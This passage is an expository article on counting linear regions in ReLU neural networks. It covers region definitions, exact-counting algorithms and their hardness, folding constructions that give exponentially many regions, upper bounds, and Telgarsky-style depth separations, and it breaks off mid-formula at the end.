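# Linear regions in ReLU networks: how many are possible and how many gradient descent produces

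## What a linear region is and how regions are counted

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The most common kind today uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many pieces, called linear regions. On each region, the network's output is an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

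Since 2014, researchers have treated the number of linear regions as a standard measure of how complicated a function a network can express. By this measure, depth appears to make networks much more expressive. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons can have at least 34,668,544 linear regions if its weights are chosen to produce many regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) predicts about 4,608 for the same network with random weights, as at the start of training. To tell which number is closer to the count for a trained network, we need a definition of a region and a way to count them.

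### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias. The result, z = w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is on (or active) when z is positive and off otherwise. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The depth of the network is the number of hidden layers, and the width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The notation [32, 32, 32] means three hidden layers of width 32, for a total of 96 neurons. The final output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a bias, usually with no ReLU applied.

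All the complexity comes from the ReLUs. Without a nonlinear operation, a network with any number of layers is a single affine function, because an affine function of an affine function is affine, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

Training starts from random weights and biases, called the initialisation, and adjusts them. Hanin and Rolnick, for example, draw each weight from a normal distribution whose variance is 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and each bias from a much narrower normal distribution. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct outputs on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and bias, and moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual variant, stochastic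 gradient descent, uses only a subset of the examples at each step. This process is not guaranteed to reach the best possible weights, so training may never find some of the functions that the network can compute.

### Breakpoints on a line

With a single input x, everything fits on a graph. A neuron that computes max(0, x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises, so it has one breakpoint. A network with one hidden layer adds up several such functions, and each neuron contributes its own breakpoint. Take three neurons:

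f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

The slope of f is 0 for negative x. At x = 0 the first neuron turns on and the slope becomes 1. At x = 1 the second turns on and the slope drops to −1, and at x = 2 the third turns on and the slope returns to 0. The graph is a single bump of height 1 with four affine pieces. In general, a network with one hidden layer of m neurons has at most m + 1 pieces on a line.

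A neuron in a second layer can add more than one breakpoint. Suppose we add one with pre-activation f(x) − 1/2. It turns on at x = 1/2, when the bump rises past 1/2, and off again at x = 3/2, when the bump falls back, so it produces two breakpoints. A neuron in a later layer adds a breakpoint each time its pre-activation passes through zero, which can happen many times because the pre-activation is no longer a straight line. Hanin and Rolnick's formula bounds the number of pieces on an interval by 1 plus the total number of these crossings, summed over all neurons.

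### Activation regions and linear regions

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. Within a region, each ReLU either always passes its argument or always outputs zero, so the network computes a single affine function. Each neuron's pre-activation is also affine in the input, so the region is the solution set of linear inequalities, one per neuron, and is therefore a convex polyhedron.

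A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. Hanin and Rolnick define linear regions as the connected pieces that remain after removing all inputs where the gradient of the output is discontinuous. The gradient is discontinuous only where some neuron switches on or off, but a neuron can switch without causing a discontinuity. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and can have more.

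The two-layer example has six activation regions, because its neurons switch at 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 2. It has only four linear regions, because its output, max(0, f(x) − 1/2), is zero up to 1/2, rises until x = 1, falls until 3/2 and is zero afterwards. The switches at 0 and 2 don't affect the output because the second layer, here a single neuron, is off on both sides of them. Two activation regions can also form a single linear region when the neurons' changes in slope cancel exactly. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two neurons that switch at x = 0, but it computes the function x, which has no breakpoint.

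Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, which causes few problems when the weights are random. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, with probability 1, two activation regions have different gradients as long as every layer has at least one neuron on in each region. That rules out coincidences like the one just described and leaves dead layers as the only cause of merging. Dead layers are more common in narrow networks. Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, points out that a neuron in a later layer receives no negative inputs, so it stays off for good if its weights and bias are all negative or zero. With k incoming weights and symmetric random choices, this has probability 1/2^(k+1), which is one in eight at width 2 and about one in 8.6 billion at width 32. Wang generated 5,000 random networks with seven inputs and five layers of two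 neurons, and found an average of 8.0 linear regions, or 10.39 after leaving out the networks whose output was constant. The two averages imply that about a quarter of the networks had a single region.

### Six definitions in use

The distinction between activation regions and linear regions is the largest of several. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions used in the literature under the same or similar names. The table lists each definition with its count for one of the paper's examples, a six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from inputs x and y.

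| Definition | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 8 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if the set is full-dimensional | 6 |
| Convex region | one piece in the most economical division into convex polyhedra | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest open connected set with one affine function | 3 |
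| Closed connected region | a largest closed connected set with one affine function | 3 |
| Affine region | all inputs with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

Each definition in the list gives a count no higher than the one before it. Hanin and Rolnick use "activation regions" for the proper activation regions in the list and "linear regions" for the open connected regions.

The last three definitions agree in the example but not always. The bump f has four connected pieces but three affine regions, since it is zero both to the left of 0 and to the right of 2. The count can also depend on whether regions are open or closed. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two opposite quarters of the plane that touch only at the origin. That shared point connects the two quarters if regions are closed but not if they are open, so the function has five closed connected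 regions and six open ones.

When there are few inputs, the choice among definitions that depend only on the function matters little to whether the number of regions grows exponentially. Stargalla and colleagues cite a bound by Zanotti under which, for n inputs, the number of open connected regions grows at most like the (n + 1)th power of the number of affine regions. With two inputs, for example, if the number of affine regions grows polynomially, so does the number of open connected regions. No such bound relates activation regions to linear regions. If the last hidden layer is off for every input, the output is constant and has one linear region, but the layers below may still have any number of activation patterns.

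### Counting regions in one hidden layer

An exact formula gives the number of activation regions for a network with a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. This set is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with n, meaning a flat set of dimension n − 1. The hyperplanes of all m neurons divide the input space into the activation regions. The formula assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. Random weights satisfy this condition with probability one.

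Let r(m, n) be the number of pieces, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is itself a space of dimension n − 1, and the other m − 1 hyperplanes cut it into r(m − 1, n − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two. Hence

r(m, n) = r(m − 1, n) + r(m − 1, n − 1),

starting from one region when there are no hyperplanes. Writing C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of m, the rule C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1) turns this into

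r(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n).

For m = 96 neurons and n = 2 inputs, the sum is 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657. When m is much larger than n, the last term dominates and the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, which here is 96²/2 = 4,608. Hanin and Rolnick's prediction of 4,608 for the network [32, 32, 32] at random weights is this one-layer value for the same 96 neurons. In one layer, activation regions and linear regions coincide if no two neurons share a hyperplane and no output weight is zero, because crossing a hyperplane then always changes the gradient.

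When a layer has no more neurons than inputs (m ≤ n), the sum equals 2^m, so every possible activation pattern occurs. For example, a single layer of 96 neurons that takes 28 × 28 pixel images (784 inputs) has 2^96 regions, or about 8 × 10^28. A large count over the whole input space is therefore a sign of depth only when the number of inputs is small.

### Bent hyperplanes

In a deeper network, the first layer still cuts the input space along hyperplanes. A second-layer neuron takes as input the first layer's outputs, which are affine in the network's input within any one activation region of the first layer. The neuron's zero set inside that region is therefore a piece of a hyperplane, if it enters the region at all. The neuron's gradient changes across a first-layer hyperplane, and its zero set continues on the other side at a different angle. Hanin and Rolnick call these sets bent hyperplanes.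 They prove that, for all but a measure-zero set of weights, the zero set of a neuron in layer j coincides with a single hyperplane inside each activation region of the first j − 1 layers. It therefore bends only where it meets the zero set of a neuron from an earlier layer.

For example, suppose two first-layer neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1. The first layer divides the plane into four quadrants. The pre-activation is zero along a bent line that follows y = 1 where only y is positive, slants from (0, 1) to (1, 0) where both are positive, and follows x = 1 where only x is positive. Where both are negative, the pre-activation is −1, so the line doesn't enter that quadrant. The line splits each of the other three quadrants in two, which raises the number of regions from four to seven, as a third straight line would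 have done.

A bent zero set creates more regions than a straight cut only when it passes through more existing regions, which it can do by turning back or splitting into several parts. For example, if the bump is extended to two inputs, the zero set of the neuron on top of it consists of two parallel lines, x = 1/2 and x = 3/2, whereas a first-layer neuron would have only one. If each layer repeats such folding, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

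### Counting exactly on a line or in a plane

Hanin and Rolnick count regions exactly with a program that adds neurons one at a time, from the first hidden layer to the last. The program keeps a list of regions and the affine functions that hold on each. For each new neuron, it evaluates the pre-activation at the corners of every region. If the pre-activation has the same sign at every corner, the neuron does not cut the region. Otherwise, the program splits the region along the line where the pre-activation is zero.

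The three first-layer neurons of the bump example divide the interval from −1 to 3 into four pieces, with endpoints −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. At these points the second-layer pre-activation f(x) − 1/2 takes the values −1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. Its sign changes on the second and third pieces, so each of them splits in two, giving six activation regions in total. The same method works in a plane, where the pieces are polygons instead of intervals.

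That yields activation regions. To get linear regions, a program has to merge neighbours that have the same affine function, and the result depends on how a linear region is defined. Wang's algorithm, which works in any dimension and uses linear programming to discard empty regions, merges activation regions that have the same function and are connected to each other. Stargalla and colleagues show that this does not produce the maximal connected sets Wang defined. They correct the algorithm by merging two regions only when they share a boundary of dimension n − 1 (in the plane, a full edge), which gives the open connected regions.

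Hanin and Rolnick's procedure also works in three or more dimensions but becomes slow, because the number of regions grows like the number of neurons raised to the input dimension. Networks that take images as input have hundreds of input dimensions, so researchers count regions on a slice of the input space instead. For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on the plane through the origin and two random training images, or on the line through the origin and one image, and averaged the counts over several choices of images.

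A point in a plane has two coordinates, so counting regions in a planar slice is the same as counting them for a two-input network with the same hidden layers but different first-layer weights. For the single layer of 96 neurons, a plane can therefore cross at most 4,657 of the 2^96 regions. The count also depends on where the plane lies, and a plane through the origin and two digits consists mostly of blends of digits that no one would write. Activation regions are convex, so a plane meets each one in a single piece or not at all, and none is counted twice in a slice. Linear regions need not be convex, so a plane can pass through one in two separate places.

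In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) use a different method, which keeps all the inputs but restricts them to a bounded domain. They represent each neuron by a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and write the network as a set of linear constraints on these variables and the inputs. A mixed-integer solver can then list every activation pattern, meaning every combination of zeros and ones that some input produces. Serra and Ramalingam call full enumeration prohibitive, so they estimate the number of patterns instead. They add random constraints that require an even or an odd number of neurons in some chosen set to be on, each of which removes about half of the remaining patterns. If solutions usually survive r such constraints, then there are at least roughly 2^r patterns, with a probability that can be calculated.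 The estimates have similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts and take considerably less time to compute.

### Why exact counting is hard

Counting regions is slow partly because the problem itself is hard. Wang proved that deciding whether a network has more than K linear regions is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of search problems that have no known fast algorithm. Stargalla and colleagues note that Wang's proof covers only networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They extend the result to networks with two hidden layers, even for K = 1.

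Their proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. One part of the network outputs zero at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and a negative value everywhere else. Another part subtracts a penalty for each clause of the formula that such a point violates. The network then adds a small constant, 1/(n + 1), and a final ReLU sets negative values to zero. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one linear region. If an assignment satisfies it, the output has a small bump at the corresponding point, so the network has more than one region. Deciding whether a network has more than one region is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied.

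With three hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions is hard in the worst case. A modified network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 1 + 2ⁿ regions if it has a solution, so any efficient method that reliably estimated the count to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 would also determine whether the formula has a solution. The paper has no such result for the activation-based definitions at two or more layers.

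For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, which makes it at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. The sum of C(m, i) is quick to compute, but it assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position. The hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes intersect in special ways, for instance by all passing through the origin with directions taken from a graph.

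These are all worst-case results, and the hard instances have many inputs. It is still possible to count a few thousand polygons in the plane for a network of 96 neurons. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether faster algorithms are possible in general for networks trained by gradient descent, which seem to have fewer regions than the maximum.

In practice, regions can be counted exactly across a whole high-dimensional input space only for very small networks. Wang ran the counting algorithm on a cluster for networks trained on MNIST, and it could barely finish in reasonable time with fewer than 20 neurons. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) observed in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that earlier studies of linear regions had kept to small networks and plain layered ones. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, still describe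 computing the complete arrangement of regions as intractable for most networks. Published exact counts therefore come from networks with very few neurons, networks with one or two inputs, or lines and planes through a larger input space.

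## Weights that give exponentially many regions

On a line, two neurons per layer are enough to double the number of affine pieces with every layer. The construction repeats a single function, the tent map:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The first neuron gives the graph a slope of 2. The second turns on at x = 1/2 and reduces the slope by 4, to −2. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built deep networks out of this function, which he calls the mirror map. He applies another ReLU to the whole expression, which makes the output zero outside [0, 1]. Omitting this extra ReLU doesn't change the function inside the interval, and each copy then takes one layer instead of two.

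### From the tent map to the sawtooth

On [0, 1] the tent map takes values in [0, 1], so its output can be the input to another copy. The second copy takes T(x) as input, but the first layer passes on the outputs of its two neurons, a and b, separately. Since T(x) = 2a − 4b, the second layer's neurons compute ReLU(2a − 4b) and ReLU(2a − 4b − 1/2), which are the two neurons of a tent map applied to T(x). Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the general rule that an affine step between two layers needs no extra neurons, because the weights of the next layer can absorb it.

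With one layer, the graph has two pieces, which meet at x = 1/2. The second layer applies T again, so its output peaks where T(x) = 1/2, which happens at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. T(T(x)) therefore rises to 1 at 1/4, falls to 0 at 1/2, rises to 1 again at 3/4 and falls to 0 at 1, which makes four pieces. Each piece crosses 1/2 once, at x = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. A third layer puts a peak at each of these points and produces eight pieces.

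The doubling can continue because every piece runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Each piece crosses 1/2 exactly once, and the next layer splits it there and stretches both halves to the full range from 0 to 1, so the layer after that can split them again. The old breakpoints remain because the graph still reverses direction at them. After L layers, the function is a sawtooth made from 2L neurons, with 2^L pieces, each with slope 2^L or −2^L. Ten layers (20 neurons) give 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,023 neurons to match that, because each neuron contributes only one breakpoint.

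Telgarsky traces the difference to two rules about functions of one variable. If f has k pieces and g has l pieces, their sum has at most k + l, because it can only bend where f or g bends. The composition f(g(x)) can have as many as k·l, because the values of g on a single affine piece can cover all the pieces of f. Widening a layer adds terms to a sum, while adding a layer composes another function. Composition does not always multiply the number of pieces. If the first tent had a height of 0.4 instead of 1, its output would never reach 1/2, so the second neuron of the next layer would stay off and that layer would add no pieces.

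### Folding a plane

The tent map sends x and 1 − x to the same value. Later layers receive only that value, so the network's output on the right half of the interval mirrors its output on the left half. The layer folds the interval at its midpoint and stretches the result back to full length.

Pascanu and colleagues fold a plane in the same way. Four neurons compute max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). Adding the first two gives |x₁| and adding the last two gives |x₂|, which places all four quadrants on top of one another. If the next layer shifts the result so that the axes cut through it again, another four neurons can repeat the fold, and 16 parts of the plane then coincide. The last layer cuts the folded plane along straight lines, and each cut appears in every part.

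Depth raises the maximum number of regions even in small networks. With two inputs, some weights give a [4, 4] network at least 44 regions, while a single layer of eight neurons has at most 37. With twelve neurons, some weights give a [4, 4, 4] network at least 176 regions, while a single layer has at most 79.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, made folding the basis of a general theorem. In their construction, a layer can fold each coordinate many times at once. Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, write out the weights for the interval [0, 1]. A group of p neurons computes

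max(0, px) − max(0, 2px − 2) + max(0, 2px − 4) − …,

and the last of the p terms contains 2px − 2(p − 1). The graph starts with slope p and reverses at 1/p, 2/p and so on, so it has p pieces, each of which covers the full range from 0 to 1. For p = 2 this is the tent map.

With several inputs, the construction divides the neurons of a layer into equal groups, one for each input coordinate. In a layer of 32 neurons with two inputs, 16 neurons fold the horizontal coordinate and 16 fold the vertical one. This divides the unit square into 16 × 16 = 256 small squares, and the layer maps each of them onto the whole unit square. The next layer folds that square in the same way, which divides each small square into 256 smaller ones.

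### The lower bound

For a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none smaller than n₀, Montúfar and colleagues prove that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ · … · ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ · [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Each of the first L − 1 factors comes from one folding layer. The layer has ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ neurons available for each coordinate, so it folds that coordinate into ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ strips. Raising this number to the power n₀ gives the number of cells that the strips form together. The last layer instead cuts the folded cube along hyperplanes in general position, and the sum is the one-layer count from the previous section. No regions are lost by counting only inside the cube, because the set of hyperplanes can be shrunk and shifted until all of its regions reach into the cube.

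In a [32, 32, 32] network with two inputs, the first two layers produce 16² · 16² = 65,536 cells. The last layer's 32 lines divide each cell into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, for a total of 34,668,544, compared with at most 4,657 for a single layer of 96 neurons. A fourth layer of width 32 would multiply the bound by 256, to about 8.9 billion, while a single layer of 128 neurons has at most 8,257 regions.

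Comparing networks with equal numbers of neurons favours the deep network partly because it has more parameters. Counting the output layer, [32, 32, 32] has 2,241 weights and biases, while one layer of 96 neurons has 385. A single layer with 2,241 parameters has 560 neurons and at most 157,081 regions, and the deep network still has at least 220 times as many regions.

The 2014 theorem improved on an earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues, which has the same formula without the power n₀ and gives 16 · 16 · 529 = 135,424 for this network. In their proof, a layer of 32 neurons with two inputs forms 16 pairs, and each pair is the only one active in some part of the plane. The next layer's weights map each of these 16 parts onto a set that contains the same disc. The 2014 proof instead uses the neurons as two groups of 16, which yields 256 matching parts per layer.

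Nakahara and colleagues state as a lemma that if g maps each of its regions one-to-one onto the domain of f, then the number of regions of f(g(x)) is the product of the two counts. This is true for activation regions, but linear regions can merge across a fold. For example, max(0, 1/2 − x) has two pieces on [0, 1], since it falls to zero at 1/2 and stays there. Applied after the tent map, it has three pieces instead of four, because the two flat parts meet at the fold. The lower bound still holds because the last layer can avoid flat parts. Each line in that layer fixes where a neuron switches, but the side on which the neuron is active can be chosen so that every region has at least one active neuron. With generic output weights, no two mirror-image regions then share an affine function.

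All 65,536 cells contain the same 529 regions, shrunk and reflected. The network's 34 million affine functions cannot vary independently, because 2,241 parameters determine them all. Pascanu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a network whose pieces could all vary independently would grossly overfit, whereas one with linked pieces represents only functions with some repeated structure. The count therefore measures how finely the network can divide the input space, and is much less informative about how freely the affine functions on those regions can vary.

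### Upper bounds

N neurons can be on or off in 2^N combinations, which Montúfar and colleagues give as a first upper limit on the number of regions. A network with 96 neurons and two inputs cannot come close to this limit.

Counting layer by layer gives a better limit. Suppose the earlier layers have divided a line into r pieces. Within each piece, the pre-activation of each neuron in the next layer is affine, so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of n neurons therefore splits each piece into at most n + 1 parts, and the line into at most r(n + 1). The whole network therefore divides the line into at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) pieces, which is 33³ = 35,937 for [32, 32, 32].

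Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that if every layer has at least three neurons, some weights reach this limit exactly. The bound of Montúfar and colleagues gives 32 · 32 · 33 = 33,792 here. This is below the limit because every neuron in their folding function is off to the left of zero. The function maps that whole half-line to a single value, so later layers cannot divide it. Serra and colleagues choose weights that don't map any piece to a single value, so a layer of n neurons makes n + 1 usable pieces instead of n.

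With more inputs, a layer of n neurons cuts each existing region along at most n hyperplanes, so it multiplies the number of regions by at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, n₀). For [32, 32, 32] and two inputs, the limit is 529³ = 148,035,889. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler bound. With L layers of width n, the number of activation patterns is at most of order n^(L·n₀), whatever the weights. When the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the lower bound from folding grows at the same rate in n, so no other construction could beat folding by more than a constant factor.

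Serra and colleagues also raise the lower bound for networks with several inputs by replacing ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ with ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ + 1 when every layer has at least 3n₀ neurons. The table gives the bounds for networks with two inputs and 96 neurons divided among one to four layers.

| Hidden layers | Lower bound, Montúfar and colleagues | Lower bound, Serra and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [96] | 4,657 | 4,657 | 4,657 |
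| [48, 48] | 677,952 | 735,625 | 1,385,329 |
| [32, 32, 32] | 34,668,544 | 44,182,609 | 148,035,889 |
| [24, 24, 24, 24] | 898,781,184 | 1,452,869,509 | 8,208,541,201 |

The maximum number of regions for [32, 32, 32] is therefore between about 44 million and 148 million. The gap between these bounds widens with depth, but it is much smaller than the difference in region count between one layer and three.

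### When one layer can have more regions

Depth loses its advantage when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. With four inputs and four neurons, a single layer can produce all 2⁴ = 16 activation patterns. In the network [2, 2], the first layer makes four regions, one for each pattern of its two neurons. Where both neurons are on, the layer's output varies in two dimensions, and the second layer can divide the region into four. In the two regions where only one neuron is on, the output varies along a line, which the second layer's two neurons can divide into at most three parts. Where both are off, the output is a single point, so the second layer cannot divide the region. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11.

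Serra and colleagues' general upper bound follows from the same observation. It is the sum of the products C(n₁, j₁)·…·C(n_L, j_L) over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which no j_l exceeds n₀, n_l or the difference n_i − j_i for any earlier layer i. That difference represents the number of active neurons in layer i, which limits the dimension of the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For two inputs and layers of at least four neurons, the limit n_i − j_i excludes no lists, and the bound reduces to the product of sums used in the table.

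When a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, splitting the neurons into several layers of equal width lowers the maximum number of linear regions. As layers are added, the ratio of this maximum to the single-layer maximum tends to zero. The reduction is modest for two layers. With 784 inputs, the bound for two layers of 48 neurons is about 54 per cent of the 2^96 regions that one layer of 96 neurons can have. Both numbers are exponential in the number of neurons, so counting regions over the whole input space barely distinguishes the two networks.

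The bound is also more sensitive to narrow layers near the input than to narrow layers near the output. If the first layer has only one neuron, later layers receive a single number computed from the input, so the boundaries of all their neurons are parallel, no matter how wide those layers are.

### Other kinds of network

Convolutional networks apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of the input. The hyperplanes of such a layer are usually not in general position, so the standard one-layer formula overestimates the number of regions. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the exact maximum for one layer. For three inputs in a row and d filters that each cover two neighbours, the maximum is d³ + d² + d + 1. Eight filters therefore make 16 neurons and at most 585 regions, compared with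 at most 697 for 16 neurons that each receive all three inputs.

For several layers, Xiong and colleagues fold as before and obtain a lower bound that grows exponentially with depth, but their upper bound can be much larger. In one two-layer example with four inputs, the maximum number of regions is between 4,680 and 819,115. They sampled two billion inputs at random weights and found 4,822 regions, slightly more than the lower bound.

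Nakahara and colleagues study how the lower bound changes when every weight and bias must be −1, 0 or 1, a restriction that saves memory and computation. The folding weights are whole numbers, and a network can multiply by a whole number by copying a value that many times and adding the copies. The copying uses neurons and an extra layer. With two inputs and width 32, a fold now makes 5 strips per coordinate instead of 16 and needs two layers instead of one. The bound still grows exponentially with depth. They estimate that matching the bound for unrestricted weights requires doubling the width and then either squaring it or doubling the depth. This estimate assumes that every second layer omits the ReLU. If all layers use ReLUs, the width must double once more.

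A mixture-of-experts layer, a common component of large language models, contains N small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each input, and only the k with the highest scores run. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, count the parts of the input space in which both the chosen experts and their activation pattern stay fixed. (The output need not be exactly affine there, because the weight given to each expert varies with the input.) If each expert has H neurons, every choice of k experts brings kH neurons into play, so with n₀ inputs the count is at most

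C(N, k) · [C(kH, 0) + … + C(kH, n₀)].

For a two-dimensional input and eight experts of 16 neurons each, with two experts chosen at a time, this is 28 · 529 = 14,812. An ordinary layer that runs the same 32 neurons on every input has at most 529 regions.

Su and colleagues also state a lower bound of order C(N, k) · H^n₀, which relies on a lemma that some router can select every possible set of k experts. The lemma holds when there are at least as many inputs as experts, because the router can then set all the scores independently, but it fails when there are few inputs. With one input and ten experts, each of the 45 pairs of scores ties at most once as the input varies, unless the two scores are identical. The experts can therefore appear in at most 46 different orders, so the router can select at most 46 of the 252 possible sets of five. Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound needs a condition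 on the number of inputs.

### How special the weights are

The lower bounds for deep networks all rely on weights chosen by hand, so they prove only that at least one setting of the weights gives so many regions. Montúfar and colleagues also show that nearby settings give at least as many, because every region has some volume and a small enough change to the weights cannot remove any. Weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range therefore have a positive probability of giving that many regions, "even though it may be very small". They do not estimate this probability, and with 2,241 parameters it could be minute. If each parameter had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, for example, the probability would be 10^−2,241.

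Raghu and colleagues objected in 2016 that functions built this way are extreme by design, and that there was no evidence that networks trained on data ever resemble them. The proofs can't settle this objection because they don't cover how gradient descent changes the weights. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about the sawtooth in *From Approximation to Emergence*, noting that it shows that a compact deep representation exists, but not that training will find it.

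For a single layer, random weights put the hyperplanes in general position with probability one, so the typical number of regions is the maximum. In deeper networks, the maximum grows exponentially with depth, but the bound that Hanin and Rolnick prove for the average over random weights does not depend on depth.

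## What the constructions prove about approximation

A network that can produce 2^L affine pieces has an advantage only if some function needs that many. Approximation theory measures the advantage by how many neurons or weights a network needs to come within a given error of a target function. Some of its theorems are depth separations, which prove that a small deep network can approximate a function that would take exponentially many neurons in a shallower one. Others give rates, which describe how fast the error falls as the network grows. Many results of both kinds use the sawtooth.

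### Why a shallow network cannot follow the sawtooth

In 2015, Telgarsky built a classification problem from the sawtooth. The data are n = 2^k equally spaced points, 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k and so on, labeled alternately 0 and 1. A network gives a point the label 1 if its output there is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The k-fold sawtooth is 0 at even multiples of 1/2^k and 1 at odd multiples, so it labels every point correctly.

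A function with few pieces can't do this. If it has t affine pieces, it crosses 1/2 at most once inside each piece and, if it jumps, at most once at each boundary between pieces. Its label is therefore constant on each of at most 2t intervals. The correct labels alternate, so at least a third of the labels are wrong in any interval with three or more points. The intervals with one or two points together contain at most 4t points, so even if we count no mistakes there, the share of wrong labels is at least (n − 4t)/(3n).

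Adding two piecewise linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, while composing them can give up to the product. The limit on the number of pieces in a network therefore grows polynomially with the width of its layers and exponentially with the number of layers. With one input, the network [32, 32, 32], which has 96 neurons, has at most 35,937 pieces. On 2^20 = 1,048,576 points with alternating labels, it mislabels at least 28 per cent whatever its weights are. A network with 20 layers of two neurons, 40 in total, can label every point correctly.

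Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to the average error over the cube [0, 1]^d. For every whole number k, he constructs a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons, counting the output as a layer. Its function f satisfies

∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx ≥ 1/64

for every g that a ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can compute. The function f consists of k³ + 4 copies of the tent map applied to the first coordinate, and each copy uses three neurons in two layers. For comparison, the constant function 1/2 has an average error of 1/4.

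The proof divides the line into stretches on which f stays on one side of 1/2. Let c(f) be the number of these stretches and c(g) the corresponding number for g. Because f keeps alternating while g stays on one side, g is on the opposite side of 1/2 from f throughout at least a fraction ½(1 − 2c(g)/c(f)) of f's stretches. Telgarsky chooses the network sizes so that c(g) is at most c(f)/4, which makes this fraction at least 1/4. On each such stretch, |f − g| is at least |f − 1/2|, and the area between f and g is at least 1/(16c(f)). There are at least c(f)/4 such stretches, so the total area is at least 1/64.

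With more than one input, the same argument applies along every line parallel to the first axis, and averaging over these lines gives the theorem. The hard function still varies in only one direction.

The theorem first rules out a shallow network with more neurons than the deep one at k = 13. There the deep network has 4,402 layers and 6,603 neurons, and the shallow one is allowed 13 layers and 8,192 neurons. At k = 12, the deep network has 5,196 neurons, more than the 4,096 allowed in the shallow one. The deep network is this large partly because the theorem also covers neurons that compute maxima or polynomials, as well as sums of decision trees. For ReLU networks alone, the same proof works with roughly k² copies of the tent map instead of k³.

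### Wider families of hard functions

Telgarsky listed as a weakness of his 2015 result that it covers only a countable family of functions, one for each k. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, constructed continuous families instead. Each of k hidden layers applies a zigzag with w pieces, and the w − 1 breakpoints inside a zigzag can lie anywhere as long as they stay in order. The composition has w^k pieces, and k(w − 1) breakpoints and one overall scale can vary freely. A ReLU network with j hidden layers, where j ≤ k, needs at least

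½ · j · w^(k/j) − 1

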